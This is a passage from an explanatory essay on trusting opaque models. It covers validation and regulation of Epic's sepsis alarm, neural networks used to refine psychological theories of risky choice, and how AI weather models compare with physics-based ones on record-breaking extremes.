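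Juan Durán and colleagues have developed a theory of when such trust is justified, called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. People trust their own memories on this basis. For computer models, Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) look for four kinds of evidence: checks of the code and its results, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the past record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine and add that a doctor may be justified in believing an output and still have to decide whether acting on it is right.

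Critics reply that a record of reliability covers only the conditions in which people tested the system. Mangalam and Kiyono worry that unreadable models work until they fail, and that nobody can then work out why. They imagine a patient who looks well but has a predicted sepsis risk of 73%. The doctor would want to know whether the score reflects an early change in the patient's vital signs or only that the patient takes the same drugs as many people with sepsis. A reliabilist could answer that the doctor needs to know only how often patients who look well and have that score turn out to have sepsis. That would be enough if the hospital had seen many such patients, but often it will have seen too few.

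The comparison with aspirin is also weaker than it looks. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly, but an input such as "blood culture ordered" can mean something different in another hospital, or in the same hospital a year later. Evidence about a model therefore goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug. Tests on past patients also can't cover unprecedented events, a problem weather forecasters share.

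The Epic case is still compatible with London's argument. The original alarm failed the kind of test London asks for, and the Michigan researchers didn't need the formula to run it. The mistake was to rely on a record from other hospitals that used another definition of sepsis. But some knowledge of the mechanism improved the testing. Anyone who knows that antibiotics are an input has a reason to check the scores from before doctors prescribe antibiotics, rather than rely only on the AUC over the whole stay, which looks excellent at 0.87.

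### What hospitals can do instead of reading a model

A hospital can begin by testing the model on its own patients. This is necessary even for a model already fitted to each site. In Wong and colleagues' study, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have missed many of them with Emory's cut-off of 37.

The cleanest local test is a silent trial, in which the software calculates scores for current patients but doesn't show them to anyone, so they can't influence treatment. Dutta and colleagues ran one on the second version of the alarm at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, between March and August 2024. Wong and colleagues could not run one because their hospitals already depended on the alarm.

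The silent trial's overall AUC of 0.89 makes the alarm look better than it is, because in 68% of the visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. At the best-balanced cut-off for that group, the alarm would have caught 69% of the sepsis cases but gone off for 36% of all the group's patients.

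Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. The AUC held up when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, and they concluded that the new version no longer depended on doctors' suspicion. That conclusion seems too strong, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which was the most common first sign of suspicion in Kamran and colleagues' data. Wong and colleagues' results are more reassuring, since the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when they stopped counting at the earliest order of any kind.

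Another check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. About one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should develop sepsis. Epic's scores fail this test if staff read them as percentages, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as percentages, predicted and actual risk differed by about five percentage points on average, although only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. Staff can still use such scores to decide whom to check first.

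Someone has to keep checking an alarm after it goes live. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and saw no decline, but their study lasted less than six months. Singh has called for models that hospitals can easily test and then turn off if they aren't useful. A hospital could decide in advance when to turn an alarm off. Suppose it expects 20% of alerts to be real and plans to suspend the alarm if the monthly share falls below 12%. With 100 alerts a month, the share typically varies by about four percentage points by chance, so a fall to 12% would be a fairly clear warning. With 25 alerts a month, it typically varies by about eight points, and the hospital would need four months of data to be equally sure.

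Even an accurate alarm may not help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's alarm does. After a hospital introduced the original version, the odds that a sepsis patient would die there fell by 44%. But the researchers identified these patients from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Including those cases lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if the alarm saves no one.

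### What US regulators ask

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals does not. To be exempt, software must

- not analyse medical images or signals from instruments,
- work from ordinary medical information,
- support a professional's decision without directing it, and
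- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device because the alarm gives a specific warning and staff must act before they have time to review the reasons for it. By this logic, an alarm with a fully readable formula would be a device too. MedTech Dive reported that the regulatory status of such tools had been unclear until the FDA issued an earlier version of the guidance in 2022. The FDA authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, when hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's alarm.

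For less urgent software that seeks the exemption, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the test results. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Neither these recommendations nor clearance as a device requires a model that a person can read in full. Mangalam and Kiyono note that many cleared devices had been tested only on past records from a single site.

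A second agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies hospital record software. Since January 2025 it has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC abolished the requirement in October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the wider set of cuts as a way to reduce burdens and support innovation. The new rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

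## Choices between gambles: using a neural network to find a better readable theory

An opaque model can be useful even if nobody deploys it. For almost 300 years, scholars have tried to describe how people choose between risky options, and most of their theories are short formulas. Some psychologists now train neural networks on the same choices to find out how much the formulas miss and what to add to them.

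### Theories built as networks

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, asked people online to choose between pairs of gambles. They used 9,831 pairs, while the largest earlier collection had fewer than 300. About 16 people judged each pair on average, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which describes how the data were collected. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of the problems:

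- Machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95% and loses $1 with a probability of 5%.
- Machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95% and $23 with a probability of 5%.

A theory has to predict what share of people will choose A. The simplest one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. A is then worth $24.65 on average and B $21.10, so people should prefer A. Two famous theories modify this sum:

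expected utility: V = Σ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ

prospect theory: V = Σ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ is its probability. The curve u converts money into subjective value, since $20 may feel less than twice as good as $10. The curve π does the same for probabilities. In prospect theory, people typically feel losses more strongly than gains and give rare events too much weight. Either theory then predicts the share of people choosing A as

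P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(V(A) − V(B)))),

where a larger η means that people choose the gamble they value more with greater consistency.

An example with invented curves and η set to 2 shows how the theories can disagree. For expected utility in this example, the value of a payoff is the square root of its size, with a minus sign for losses. For prospect theory, the curve is the same but losses count double, and people are assumed to treat a 5% chance as 15% and a 95% chance as 85%.

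| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.95 × 5.10 − 0.05 × 1 = 4.79 | 0.95 × 4.58 + 0.05 × 4.80 = 4.59 | 60% |
| Prospect theory | 0.85 × 5.10 − 0.15 × 2 = 4.03 | 0.85 × 4.58 + 0.15 × 4.80 = 4.61 | 24% |

The answer depends heavily on the curves, which theorists used to propose by hand. Peterson and colleagues kept the formulas and had small neural networks learn the curves from the data, so that each theory could fit the data as well as possible. The learned curves resembled the ones theorists had proposed, although people overweighted rare events much less than in classic studies.

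The researchers then removed the remaining assumptions one at a time. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs where a model correctly predicts the gamble most people chose.

| Class of theory | What it assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | V = Σ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | V = Σ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ) | 82.33% |
| Value-based | V(A) is any function of A's payoffs and probabilities | not given |
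| Context-dependent | P(A) is any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Each class includes the ones above it as special cases, so with enough data, any improvement from one row to the next measures how much the dropped assumption was worsening predictions. The largest improvement came from the last step, which lets people's valuation of A depend on what B offers. The last model is an ordinary neural network with no psychological theory built in.

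The gap between prospect theory and this network is about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly 240 of the 9,831 pairs. No model could get every pair right, because the samples of people were small. If 60% of the population prefers A, a majority of 15 randomly chosen people will prefer B about 21% of the time.

### How the ranking changes with more data

A learning curve plots a model's error on new problems against the amount of data used to train it. Peterson and colleagues drew one for each theory, training on up to about 9,000 pairs and testing on the remaining 1,000 or so.

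The curves cross, so the ranking of the models depends on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, beat the original when both had only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, but lost to it when they had more. BEAST, a theory that combines expected value with four kinds of mental simulation, did best when data were scarce, but the unconstrained network overtook it when there were more. The same thing happened with the town's electricity demand, where a straight line was the better model for 30 readings and a poor one for 3,000. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple partly because small experiments could not support anything more complicated.

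A 2018 competition shows the left-hand end of these curves. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition, in which teams received data on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The organisers expressed each entry's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

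| Entry | Rank among 20 | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with BEAST's predictions among their inputs | 1 | 23.7 |
| Behavioural theory based on BEAST, without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. But *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning method, now called BEAST-GB, predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and carried over well to new experimental settings. A theory can therefore be worth including as an input even when a neural network predicts better than the theory alone.

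The 2018 winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so Plonsky and colleagues propose using BEAST's mechanisms to explain them. This post-hoc explanation has high fidelity, but it helps least where the two models disagree, and those are the cases researchers could use to improve the theory.

Model rankings also depend on which problems and people a dataset includes. *Beyond analytic bounds* notes that a comparison of 58 published models favoured a version of cumulative prospect theory, which did poorly in the competitions that BEAST won.

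### Finding what the theories left out

The unconstrained network showed that context matters, but not which parts of it. To narrow this down, Peterson and colleagues returned to the formula for prospect theory and let its curves depend on selected parts of the context. Predictions barely improved when u could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Letting π depend on both gambles' probabilities improved them slightly further.

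The researchers also looked for pairs of gambles that the older theories predicted much worse than the network did. Many were dominated pairs, in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

They used these clues to build a "mixture of theories". It has two versions of u, one treating gains and losses alike and one giving losses more weight, and two versions of π, one leaving probabilities unchanged and one exaggerating small ones. Two networks set how the curves are blended for each pair of gambles, except dominated pairs, for which the model uses a single fixed probability that people choose the better gamble. For machines A and B above, an even blend of the invented curves gives values of 4.44 and 4.60, and predicts that 42% of people will choose A.

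The mixture was 84.15% accurate, which closes about three quarters of the gap between prospect theory and the unconstrained network. It did slightly better than the network on squared error, the researchers' main measure, and it needed less data.

The model is only partly readable. A reader can plot and understand the four curves, but the blending still happens inside neural networks. Peterson and colleagues found that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which u applied. That finding is useful, but it isn't yet a rule someone could use to work out a prediction by hand.

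A fully written-out formula can come close to some of these results. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for formulas that are both short and accurate. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory from the data, and its formula for prospect theory was right on 82.4% of pairs, about the same as the version with learned curves. The best formula it found was only a little more complex. It compares the two gambles and counts only the advantages each has over the other, which fits the finding that people don't value gambles in isolation.

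Such searches may not always work, even when a good formula exists. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys any car that has at least b features from some private list. A computer can quickly find numerical weights for the features that reproduce a set of past choices. But finding weights that are all 0 or 1, which amount to a list, is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be efficient as the number of features grows. With 20 features a computer can try all million or so lists, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, far too many to try. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no readable model exists. The result concerns the hardest cases, though, so it doesn't show that readable theories of gambling are too hard to find.

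### Correcting a theory against a network instead of the data

Scientists usually improve a theory by looking at its largest errors. In a very large dataset, many of those errors are accidents. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why. Let f be the true share of people who would make a choice, y the share observed and g the theory's prediction. If the noise in y has variance σ², then

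average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ².

Only the first term on the right comes from an error in the theory. Suppose 100 people answer each of 10,000 questions on which opinion is evenly divided. Chance typically moves the observed share choosing an answer by five percentage points, but the largest deviation among the 10,000 questions will be about 20 points. A researcher who starts with the largest errors could easily miss a systematic error of ten points.

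A well-trained network partly averages out such accidents, because it uses information from many similar questions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore propose the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the data and check that it predicts better than the readable theory.
2. Find the questions on which the theory and the network disagree most.
3. Work out what those questions have in common, and add it to the theory.
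4. Refit the theory and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

This method is called Scientific Regret Minimization because it focuses on errors the theory could have avoided. It works only if the network's own errors are smaller than the noise in the data, so it needs a large dataset.

They tried it on about 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Each decision was between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value and subtracted penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters, while the network had more than 3,000.

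The theory's largest error against the raw data was on a choice between four humans and four pets. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 very similar dilemmas the actual figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise. Sampling chance could hardly produce it with 649 people, so a recording fault seems more likely. In either case, changing the theory to fit the result would have been a mistake.

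The largest disagreements between the theory and the network were more informative. Many involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The theory often predicted that the human would be sacrificed, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between the two. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, and then added other principles, such as a preference for the young. In later rounds, they added combinations of these principles.

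| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| After round 1 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After round 2 | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| After round 3 | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| After round 4 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final theory is readable in that each term has a plain meaning, but someone using it has to keep track of many exceptions. The gap was also small to begin with, at 1.2 percentage points.

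Since a network can pick up patterns that exist only in one dataset, Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns they had found on 2,086 new people. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11–28% less often than other humans. In three of four comparisons, people were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of those who did so with an adult, as predicted. The predictions about crossings without a signal all held. People treated men and overweight pedestrians in the car's path almost as if they were breaking the law, but gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

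Step 3 still depends on a person noticing what the problem cases have in common. Mullainathan and Rambachan have explored whether machine learning could automate part of this work by generating examples that show how an economic theory fails.

### Online workers and laboratory volunteers

Using a network as the standard for judging a theory is risky if the network has learned something specific to its training data. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found this problem in the gambles data. They trained networks on choices made either online or in laboratories in Israel, then tested them on both. The table converts their results to typical errors in percentage points, using the square root of the average squared error.

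| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Laboratory choices, with random decisions added | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Online choices (Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained design) | 14.2 | 11.5 |

Networks trained on laboratory choices did worse on online choices, and vice versa. Training on the far larger online dataset did not solve this. The online choices were closer to 50:50, especially in dominated pairs, where one gamble is plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that online workers chose more randomly. They added to the laboratory-trained network the assumptions that some people guess and that the rest make noisier decisions. This accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets.

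A small amount of guessing can noticeably lower the share of people who choose the better gamble. If 20% of people guess at random and 95% of the rest choose the better gamble, the observed share is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

This weakens one part of the mixture of theories. Dominated pairs were among the cases that the older theories handled worst, and the mixture assigns them a fixed probability that people choose correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from modelling inattentive workers rather than how people weigh risks. This objection applies less to the finding that people compare payoffs across gambles, although Peterson and colleagues' replication used new participants but did not take place in a laboratory.

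### From gambles to games, and to a model of all behaviour

Several of the same researchers extended the method to decisions that depend on another person. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each choose between two options, and the payoffs depend on both choices. They scored theories by "completeness", where random guessing scores 0% and an unconstrained network scores 100%.

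| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (each player makes the best reply to the other) | 24% |
| Limited reasoning, noise and dislike of risk, with fixed parameters | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Steps of reasoning and noise both vary by game | 97% |

The theories with noise use the equation for P(A) above. If option A is worth two points more than B, 88% of people choose A when η is 1, but only 62% do when η is 0.25. In the last two theories, a network sets η separately for each game, so people can be more consistent in easy games than in hard ones.

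Again, people could read the formula but not the network that set its parameters. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for simple features of the games that predicted η, and combined them into an index of complexity. The features included how many steps of reasoning a player needs and how unequal the payoffs are. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their choices in games with a higher index. But the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5 or 6% of the variation in either measure.

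Other researchers have given up the readable formula. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a large language model on written descriptions of psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. According to a summary of the published version on the NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* page, the data included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models, and also worked when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

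Critics dispute Binz and colleagues' description of Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match human answers without reaching them the way people do. Binz and colleagues would need to defend the assumption that matching behaviour is enough to make Centaur a model of cognition.

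These objections are convincing if the question is whether Centaur explains thinking. They matter less if researchers use Centaur to find where a readable theory goes wrong, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their network. That use requires only accurate predictions. Binz and colleagues present a case study in which they use Centaur to guide the development of a theory.

Another approach is to have a language model write the explanation. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) tried this on the gambles data, among others. The model named many psychological mechanisms, including both overweighting and underweighting of small probabilities. Both may occur, but a list that long can explain almost any choice after the fact. The mixture of theories is easier to prove wrong because it specifies which curve applies to which pair.

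### Whether accuracy comes at the expense of understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that in some sciences, researchers get better predictions by giving up understanding. The main examples in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) are models of how brain cells respond to images or control movement. The older models were simple sums. A scientist could tell roughly what they would predict without doing the calculation, but these models failed outside simple laboratory conditions. Neural networks predict much better, but nobody can anticipate their output this way.

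Chirimuuta thinks decoding the networks would not remove the problem, because even a network's complete equation would have too many terms to give a scientist any feeling for how the system behaves. Chirimuuta expects the same trade-off wherever the true relationships are complicated and researchers want predictions that hold outside the laboratory, including in the social sciences.

Unlike skill at Go, people's choices between two gambles can be summarised fairly compactly. The mixture of theories predicts them about as well as the unconstrained network and is much easier to understand. But among the readable theories, there is still a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. Anyone can work out the expected value of machine A in their head, and expected utility needs only one curve. The mixture needs four curves and two networks, and few people could guess its prediction for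 a new pair of gambles.

The gambles are also an easy test for a readable theory, because participants see every payoff and probability on the screen. People choosing a job or a pension rarely have that information. Chirimuuta says that simple models may be adequate under such artificial restrictions, so this success doesn't refute the claim about natural conditions.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with understanding what it represents. They accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a simple one, but argue that scientists want to understand the brain, and a model they only partly grasp may help them more with that. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob adds up two of them and understands his model perfectly, but predicts badly. Alice has an accurate model that uses all five. She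 forgets one factor and sometimes muddles the weights, but still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better.

The example relies on counting good predictions as a sign of understanding, which is close to the point in dispute. Crook and Kästner also count being able to answer questions about a phenomenon and to intervene in it, and the gambles study supports their view better on these criteria. Peterson and colleagues learned that people value a gamble partly by comparing it with the alternative. They needed the unconstrained network to measure how much this comparison matters, but they did not have to decode it. They compared its score with the scores of models that lacked one ability or another.

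That method needs readable theories that are good enough to be worth correcting. Psychologists had almost three centuries of theories about gambles to draw on, and the best were already within a few percentage points of the network. In Chirimuuta's examples from neuroscience, the readable models fall much further behind for natural images or movements. Researchers would have to add far more to those models to catch up, and the result might no longer be readable.

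## AI weather forecasts: accuracy, adoption and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters compare neural networks with physics-based models, whose code is far too large for any one person to follow, unlike the one-line formulas that psychologists can use for comparison. But each part of that code has a known meaning, and its central equations hold even in unprecedented weather. There is no such assurance for the patterns a network learns from past weather, so record-breaking weather is a hard test for it.

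### How each kind of forecast works

Both kinds usually start from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining its previous short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The analysis gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity for every cell of a three-dimensional grid.

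A physics-based model uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate each cell's values a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air is 3°C colder for every 100 km further west. In ten minutes the air moves 6 km, so the wind lowers the temperature by 0.18°C. The model adds this to the effects of sunshine, pressure and so on.

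Some weather processes are too small for the grid of a physics-based model to represent. In 2022, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, used cells about 9 km wide, which can contain a whole thundercloud. Modellers therefore write approximations that estimate the average effect of such clouds from conditions in the cell. These may work less well in extreme weather, but someone who suspects that an approximation is wrong can find it in the code, change it and rerun the forecast. A neural network's parameters aren't labelled with what they do, although researchers have begun to work out what parts of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, compute.

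A learned model gets its parameters from decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere. During training, the network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere from its state a few hours earlier, typically six. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the new starting point (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. A single graphics chip can finish a forecast in minutes, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

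Learned models still rely on physics. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining old observations with its physics-based model, and most learned models start each forecast from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF is also experimenting with a network that forecasts directly from observations.

### Everyday accuracy and adoption

Learned models now usually forecast ordinary weather more accurately than physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies. It cites results in which GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts at once, beat ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320.

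Two major centres run their own learned models alongside their physics-based ones.

| Centre | System | Forecasts per run | In operation since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | 1 | 25 February 2025 |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | 51 | 1 July 2025 |
| NOAA (US) | AIGFS | 1 | December 2025 |
| NOAA (US) | AIGEFS | 31 | December 2025 |
| NOAA (US) | HGEFS, learned and physics-based | 62 | December 2025 |

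ECMWF tested AIFS publicly four times a day from October 2023 before making it operational. It still had to release a new version in August 2025 to correct a problem with rainfall forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Both AIFS systems moved to version 2 on 12 May 2026, the same day ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system to Cycle 50r1. ECMWF then stopped running models from outside developers, including GraphCast. In December 2026 it announced experimental machine-learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

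NOAA, the US weather agency, built AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that NOAA's AI ensemble, AIGEFS, uses 9% of the computing power of its physics-based ensemble and stays useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead. Physics-based forecasting has gained about a day of useful range per decade.

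Average scores hide a common weakness of learned models. Messori and colleagues find that these models tend to be good at predicting where and when a storm will arrive, but worse at predicting how strong it will be. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models forecast the track as well as NOAA's physics-based model did, but underestimated the low-level winds. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models timed the front better than physics-based ones, which moved it too slowly, but they missed how abrupt it would be. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the learned models had simply picked up the usual speed of such fronts.

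### A test on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of weather more extreme than any in the training data for the same place and month. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value beyond these limits at midnight or noon Universal Time in 2018 or 2020 as a record, so a mild January day could be a heat record.

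The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 readings was a heat record. These heat records are not independent, because a single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Their main measure was the square root of the average squared error.

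Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three learned models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

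In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record, mostly because the forecasts were too mild. HRES's error hardly changed for cold records, and its forecasts for large heat and wind records were only slightly too mild. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to make mistakes on the same events as one another.

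### Why learned forecasts stay close to past weather

Zhang and colleagues blame extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the training data. The same problem arises in the town whose electricity demand rises by one megawatt for every degree above 15°C. An engineer who has data only up to 30°C, and predicts demand from the average for each one-degree band, has no average for hotter days. If the engineer uses the top band's average for those days, the prediction is always 14.5 megawatts above the minimum. The true figure is 20 at 35°C and 25 at 40°C, so the shortfall grows from 5.5 to 10.5 megawatts. The rule "one megawatt per degree" would stay accurate as long as people's air conditioners kept responding in the same way.

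A global model is trained on far more than one town's readings. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was roughly twice the region's maximum in the training data. The models had probably learned from similar storms elsewhere. But when researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet, it predicted the most powerful ones poorly. These results suggest that global models forecast local records better than weather with no close counterpart anywhere in their training data.

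Some learned weather models have no fixed upper limit on the heat they can forecast. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reports that 7,424 learned forecasts of summer 2023 included heat more extreme than both the observations and a traditional set of forecasts. This shows that a network can forecast unprecedented heat, but not that it gives that heat the right probability.

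The forecasts are mild partly because the models are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 36, which averages 18. Training therefore favours 39°C, a temperature that won't occur and that gives no warning of a record. A single physics-based run would give a temperature close to either 36°C or 42°C.

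The way researchers pick test cases also affects the errors they measure. Suppose a perfect forecaster predicts 39°C on many days, and the actual temperatures scatter around 39°C in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. The forecasts are right on average, but the days that turn out hotter than 40°C average 40.5°C, so the forecasts for those days look 1.5°C too low. On days above 41°C they look 2.4°C too low, and on days above 42°C, 3.3°C. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) use a general version of this argument to show that errors that grow with the margin do not prove a failure to extrapolate.

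The argument is correct, but it can't explain why HRES did better. If a physics-based run were a random draw from the possible outcomes, its forecasts on the selected days would be too low by the same amount on average and its squared error would be larger, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

### The choice of reference data

One such advantage may come from the data that researchers treat as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. This is standard practice, because it compares each model with the data it was built on. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid and measured every model against both datasets. The table gives the errors of two-day forecasts for record-breaking weather in ERA5 in 2020, in °C for heat and cold and in metres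 per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, analysis | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, analysis | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, the learned models do better than HRES when scored against ERA5 but worse when scored against the analysis. For wind, HRES does better with either reference. The two references often differ even on whether a record occurred. On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the analysis had 4,102, with only 2,548 in common.

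This weakens the finding on temperature but does not overturn it. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for live forecasting, and measured these and HRES against the analysis. HRES still did better, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its live version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include both test years. However, HRES and the analysis come from the same physics-based model and may share some errors, which would make HRES look more accurate than it is, especially at short lead times.

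### Newer models that forecast probabilities

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, calls them an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together indicate how likely each outcome is.

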